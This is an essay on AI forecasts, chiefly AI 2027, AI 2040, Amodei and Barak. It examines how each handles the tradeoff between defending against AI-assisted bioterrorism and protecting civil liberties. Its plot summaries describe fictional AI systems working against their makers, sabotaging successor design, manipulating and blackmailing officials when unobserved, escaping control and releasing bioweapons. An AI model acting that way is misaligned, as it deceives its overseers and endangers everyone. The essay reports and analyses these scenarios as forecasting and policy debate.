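In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. They present the story as their best guess, not as advice. It splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that seems to be working against its makers. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to stop and reassess in the slowdown ending.

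Bioweapons come up early. Agent-1, which OpenBrain develops in late 2025, could substantially help terrorists make them, but the company assures the government that the model will refuse. In July 2027 the company releases Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at teaching amateurs to make them. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

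The story then removes the danger in one sentence. The model is very hard to trick, so terrorists can get little help from it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. By December the public remembers that the feared bioweapons "never materialized" and trusts people who warn about AI even less.

So in *AI 2027*, a defence that restricts almost no liberty works perfectly. This is plausible for a hosted model, but the story also contains open-weight models. By early 2026 one of them matches Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model a few months before. If open models continued to trail by no more than a year, one would match Agent-1 by early 2027, and anyone could remove its refusals. An open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would follow by the middle of 2028. *AI 2027* doesn't describe what governments do about either model. Leaving out the response to the Agent-1 equivalent is harder to excuse,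 because that model would arrive months before the superintelligence.

The surveillance in the story mainly targets people who work in AI. In May 2027 the government requires security clearances at OpenBrain. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety, the last group for fear of whistleblowing. In August the government wiretaps the staff and catches the last Chinese spy. These measures affect privacy, free speech and due process, but the story gives each only a clause or two, and nobody challenges them in court.

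They also fail to stop a whistleblower, who gives *The New York Times* an internal memo about Agent-4 in October. The leak causes a public outcry, and this pressure is one of the committee's reasons for slowing down in the more hopeful ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not point this out, but a free press helps to save humanity in that ending. If the purge had been more thorough, the committee might never have faced that pressure.

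The government's emergency powers apply to companies. Officials prepare a system for shutting down data centres, and the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry, to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the act to effectively close five rival companies' AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for a share in the new arrangement.

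In the race ending, the same politicians stay in office, but they almost always accept the advice of Agent-5, Agent-4's successor. Powerful people talk to it for hours a day, and it is willing to blackmail an official when it is sure nobody will find out. In 2030, Agent-5's successor releases a dozen biological weapons and kills nearly everyone. In this forecast, AI systems that have escaped human control cause the pandemic, and by then no independent government remains to claim emergency powers.

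In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, controls the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss at some length how one of them might seize power, for instance by making the AI secretly loyal or by commanding an army of robots. To prevent this, the members give up the privacy of their own exchanges with the AI, which everyone else on the committee can read. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but the forecasters doubt that it could keep such power indefinitely without either returning it to democratic institutions or using it to end democracy. Later, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that is nominally part of the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

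*AI 2027* covers liberty in the sense of who rules in some depth, but very little of it concerns the liberties that ordinary people use every day. In its story, nobody scans people's conversations for signs of a plot, checks their DNA orders or forbids them to download a model, and it does not explain why governments would not take these measures.

In 2025 Kokotajlo told Buterin that real events would probably be messier than the forecast, and explained that he and his co-authors had been "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low". He was conceding that an AI's biological attack might lead to a chaotic war instead of killing almost everyone within hours. He was not admitting anything about civil liberties, though people who think the forecast is incomplete can fairly cite the remark.

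In the same exchange he challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario: one page on protective technologies, one on the point where the story changes, and up to three on what happens until about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would run into difficulties that essay writers can avoid. The challenge is equally fair to critics who say that *AI 2027* leaves out the tradeoff between safety and liberty, since they should also be able to describe how the missing events would unfold.

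### Plan A as a forecast

*AI 2040* is different because it is a recommendation, and it predicts only what would happen if governments adopted Plan A. It therefore can't be faulted for not predicting what governments are likely to do, but readers can still ask whether it correctly predicts how the plan would affect people's rights.

They hold themselves to a standard they call scenario scrutiny, under which the advocate of a policy should write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, because writing the story may reveal side effects that supporters have not acknowledged. This is close to the test of completeness, and few people who propose AI policies attempt it. The method worked on Plan A, since critics could object to the plan's monitoring of data centres and limits on private AI use only because the group had described them in detail.

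*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, who thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. The group also doesn't assume that adopting the plan would make people safe. In its main story, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and only just in time. The group also considers versions in which China cheats aggressively or regulators accept a flawed argument that a model is safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, doubts that the plan would work as written. He thinks its best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down.

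Plan A's privacy rules would apply only if the plan were adopted. If the chance of that were 10 per cent (an invented figure), liberty would depend on the alternatives in the other 90 per cent of cases. The group describes four: sabotaging China's projects to gain time, letting the leading company spend its lead on safety, continuing to race, and shutting everything down.

The group's view of the race explains why it accepts so many controls. It expects that people would lose control of the AI systems, and that even if they kept control, a few people, or one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The group guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies understand this and continue because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. On this view, the greatest loss of liberty would come from having no plan. Someone who objects to Plan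 A as authoritarian needs to address that risk, and can't do so with a forecast in which superintelligence arrives and markets and elections carry on as usual.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of Plan A, describes it in his essay "Selective Optimism" as an optimistic forecast. He complains that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates them. Mowshowitz adds that any story must choose one path among many, and that having no story would be worse.

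Those are reasonable answers about the plot as a whole, but Ngo's complaint is harder to dismiss when applied to privacy. The writers offer the plan's effects as predictions, and those effects include whether the promise of zero data retention would survive for ten years. Neither government needs that promise for its own protection, so the writers would need to explain why a government under pressure would keep it. Kokotajlo's willingness to extend the protection to many more users improves the recommendation, but it does not make the prediction more certain.

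### Amodei and Barak

*The Adolescence of Technology* lists dangers and remedies instead of telling a story, and it states the tradeoff more directly than either scenario. Amodei writes that AI-assisted terrorism could kill millions, but that an overreaction to it could lead to an "autocratic surveillance state".

His first defence against bioterrorism is for AI companies to block dangerous answers. The classifiers that do this make up nearly 5 per cent of inference costs for some of Anthropic's models, so a rival could save money by not using them. He therefore expects the law will eventually have to require safeguards. He would start with laws that make companies disclose what they do, and add stricter ones as the evidence becomes clearer.

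Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance with AI as entirely illegitimate, but the American government could legally carry it out by buying data. It could probably also record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

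The essay is incomplete because it does not put these events in order. Amodei would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one within a few years. He does not describe the week after such an attack, when his patient approach would be hardest to follow because legislators would be voting on emergency powers and few would want to be seen limiting them.

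In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) imagines that AI has turned out very badly by 2030, a year he does not mean literally, and asks what went wrong. The possibilities include catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people taking power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. He points out that remedies for some of these make others worse. Restricting powerful models may stop a terrorist but help a would-be dictator, while distributing them widely may do the reverse.

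If things do go badly, he thinks the likeliest cause is a "hot mess", a combination of problems none of which would have been fatal alone. His example goes roughly like this:

1. People blame AI for large job losses, and public opinion turns against it.
2. Companies build fewer data centres, compute becomes scarce, and only the richest customers get enough of it.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
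4. The American government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Only AI companies and national security agencies can use them.
5. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, and China starts a secret programme of its own.
6. One side believes it has a temporary military lead and is tempted to strike first.

Here the government's response to a limited attack helps cause a much greater danger. Neither *AI 2027* nor Amodei's essay traces the effects of a misuse incident in this way.

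The six steps are unlikely to all happen. If each had a 70 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have about a 12 per cent chance. Barak offers the scenario only as one example of how several moderate problems could combine.

The government in his essay takes away people's access to AI, but he does not mention searches of homes or messages after the attack. The reaction to September 11 suggests both would be likely. Elsewhere he calls privacy one of the strongest protections against totalitarianism, but he thinks pure zero data retention could be dangerous once models can help make powerful weapons. His compromise is to let AI systems read the data, with precise limits on what they may report, strict limits on how long the data is kept, and no human access.

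Like Bullock and colleagues, he worries about replacing officials with AI systems that obey every order. Training the AI to resist would not reassure him, because he does not want a machine to decide when to reveal state secrets. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens their own strong AI to monitor the government.

| Work | Misuse | Defensive policy | Cost to liberty | Effect on the outcome |
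|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A model could guide amateurs to a bioweapon, but its refusals hold | Hosted models, clearances, wiretaps, government direction of companies | AI workers lose privacy and jobs; little about the public | Misuse policy has almost none; control of the leading company matters a great deal |
| *AI 2040* | One reason for banning new open-weight models | Monitoring of chips and open research | Limits on private AI use and on publishing models | Very large, since superintelligence waits until 2040 |
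| Amodei | Lone attackers or terrorists could release a plague | Classifiers, disclosure laws, DNA screening, stricter rules later | A possible surveillance state, with new laws to prevent it | Discussed only in general terms |
| Barak | Terrorists use AI in a limited attack | The government withholds new models | Ordinary people lose access, and a few institutions gain power | Decisive, because secrecy feeds an arms race |

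### Reasons for leaving it out

Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly wanted to show how AI research could automate itself and where that might lead. A superintelligence that deceives its makers could take over whether or not the law requires DNA screening, so a forecast of takeover can reasonably leave screening out. But they also argue that describing the whole picture reveals connections people would otherwise miss, and they chose to include a model that could help terrorists destroy civilisation. Even with a tight word limit, they could have included a sentence explaining why the government was content to rely on one company's safeguards.

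Another defence is that events would move too fast for policy to matter. In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and December is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control, which leaves about five months for policy. Congress passed the Patriot Act in 45 days, so it could pass an emergency law in that time, though enforcing it might take longer. The forecasters also think AI could plausibly improve up to five times more slowly or more quickly than it does in their 2027. At the slowest pace, the five months would become more than two years, which is enough time to build a surveillance system. The defence is convincing if AI improves at the fastest pace, which would leave one month.

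Barak contrasts governments' quick reaction to Covid with their slow reaction to climate change, and suspects that the risks of AI may be more like those of climate change in being gradual, spread out and politically disputed. That seems right for loss of control, but a biological attack would look much more like Covid. If so, a government might rush to surveil its citizens while continuing to neglect oversight of the companies that train the most powerful systems. A forecaster who assumes that policy is always too slow would miss this possibility.

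Some people leave the problem out because they think the danger is small. If AI gives attackers little help, there should be no need for emergency powers. This reason does not apply to Amodei or *AI 2027*, since both treat the danger as serious. It is weak even for sceptics, because governments act on what they fear, as American officials did with Claude Fable 5. Sceptics have particular reason to include the government's response in a forecast, because in their view people would be losing liberty for nothing.

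### Buterin's diagnosis

In July 2026 Buterin suggested that supporters and critics of *AI 2040* talk past each other because they expect very different levels of AI capability. Mowshowitz quotes him at length and agrees. The group behind Plan A expects superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make a huge effort to stop it. Critics find the plan naive about international cooperation and a threat to freedom. But they do not think it naive to assume that superintelligence would turn out well by default, and they do not seem to worry that it could concentrate power or leave humanity defenceless.

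Buterin thinks the critics' position makes sense if AI remains a normal technology but no sense if superintelligence could arrive by 2030. He does not know which is the case. If he were sure that superintelligence was close, he would find Plan A naive and every other option "naive squared".

Forecasts of AI progress explain much of what each side leaves out. People who expect superintelligence soon tend to treat the privacy of chatbot users as a detail, because extinction would be so much worse. People who expect slower progress focus on how governments could use chip controls to restrict liberties, and leave out the possibility that superintelligence would destroy those liberties too.

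Krier instead thinks people's reactions depend on whether they most fear AI systems, companies or governments. Mowshowitz replies that these fears should depend on how capable one expects AI to become, and observes that people who equate controls on compute with dictatorship mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming. He suspects that some of them doubt it because they want to go on worrying about governments. That may be true, but people who like ambitious plans may also be too ready to believe in the danger that would justify one.

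Buterin's diagnosis fits loss of control much better than pandemics. A model has to be good at biology and laboratory advice to help somebody make a virus, but it can be far less capable than a superintelligence. Even someone who is certain that AI will remain a normal technology has to decide whether governments should read private conversations to prevent an attack. Anyone writing a forecast from that view also has to predict whether governments will.

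### The forecasts and the events of 2026

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in 2026, and the Pentagon quietly gives OpenBrain more work. OpenBrain itself decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2. The government begins to tighten its supervision only in February, mainly to stop China from stealing the model.

The US government intervened sooner than in the forecast, and its actions affected more people. Anthropic voluntarily withheld a powerful model, much as OpenBrain does in the forecast, but American officials also restricted several models, including one already on the market. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was public. Anthropic also began to store more of its customers' requests, and OpenAI became more willing to report users to the police. The forecast did not include any such effects on customers and their privacy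 before a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz says that an accurate description of the government's response to Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Similarly, in January 2020 few people would have believed a forecast that Covid would lead to months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments to citizens. Forecasters may therefore leave out drastic government action partly because readers would find it far-fetched.

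The events of 2026 did not support predictions of mass surveillance either. The strictest measures applied to only a few companies. Fable returned to the market, and Anthropic soon relaxed its storage rule. A forecast that governments would immediately begin watching everyone would have been less accurate than *AI 2027*. But no AI-assisted mass killing occurred in 2026, so we can infer little from that year about how governments would behave after one.

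The record also complicates Barak's story, because the government restricted models without waiting for an attack and later relented. His chain of events would continue only if the restrictions lasted. An attack might make them last, because officials who lifted them would risk being blamed for the next one.

*AI 2027* is thus a narrow forecast of how a superintelligence might take over, and an incomplete forecast of the society in which that happens. Amodei's essay is also incomplete. *AI 2040* includes the problem, though it may be too hopeful about privacy. Barak comes closest to passing the test, because the government's response in his forecast changes what happens next.

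A fuller account could change the outcome of *AI 2027* in either direction, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose that the alarming test of Agent-3-mini had leaked in July 2027 and Congress had passed an emergency law. If the law had put independent inspectors inside OpenBrain, they might have discovered Agent-4's sabotage before it could design a successor. If the law had instead ordered companies to scan everyone's conversations, OpenBrain would probably have given the work to its own AI. Agent-4 could then have read the messages of the people trying to expose it, and the whistleblower might never have reached a journalist. If the two laws were equally likely, and one lowered the risk of takeover by as much as the other raised it, the forecasters' overall probability would still be correct, even though they had left out the most important choice, which was what kind of law to pass.
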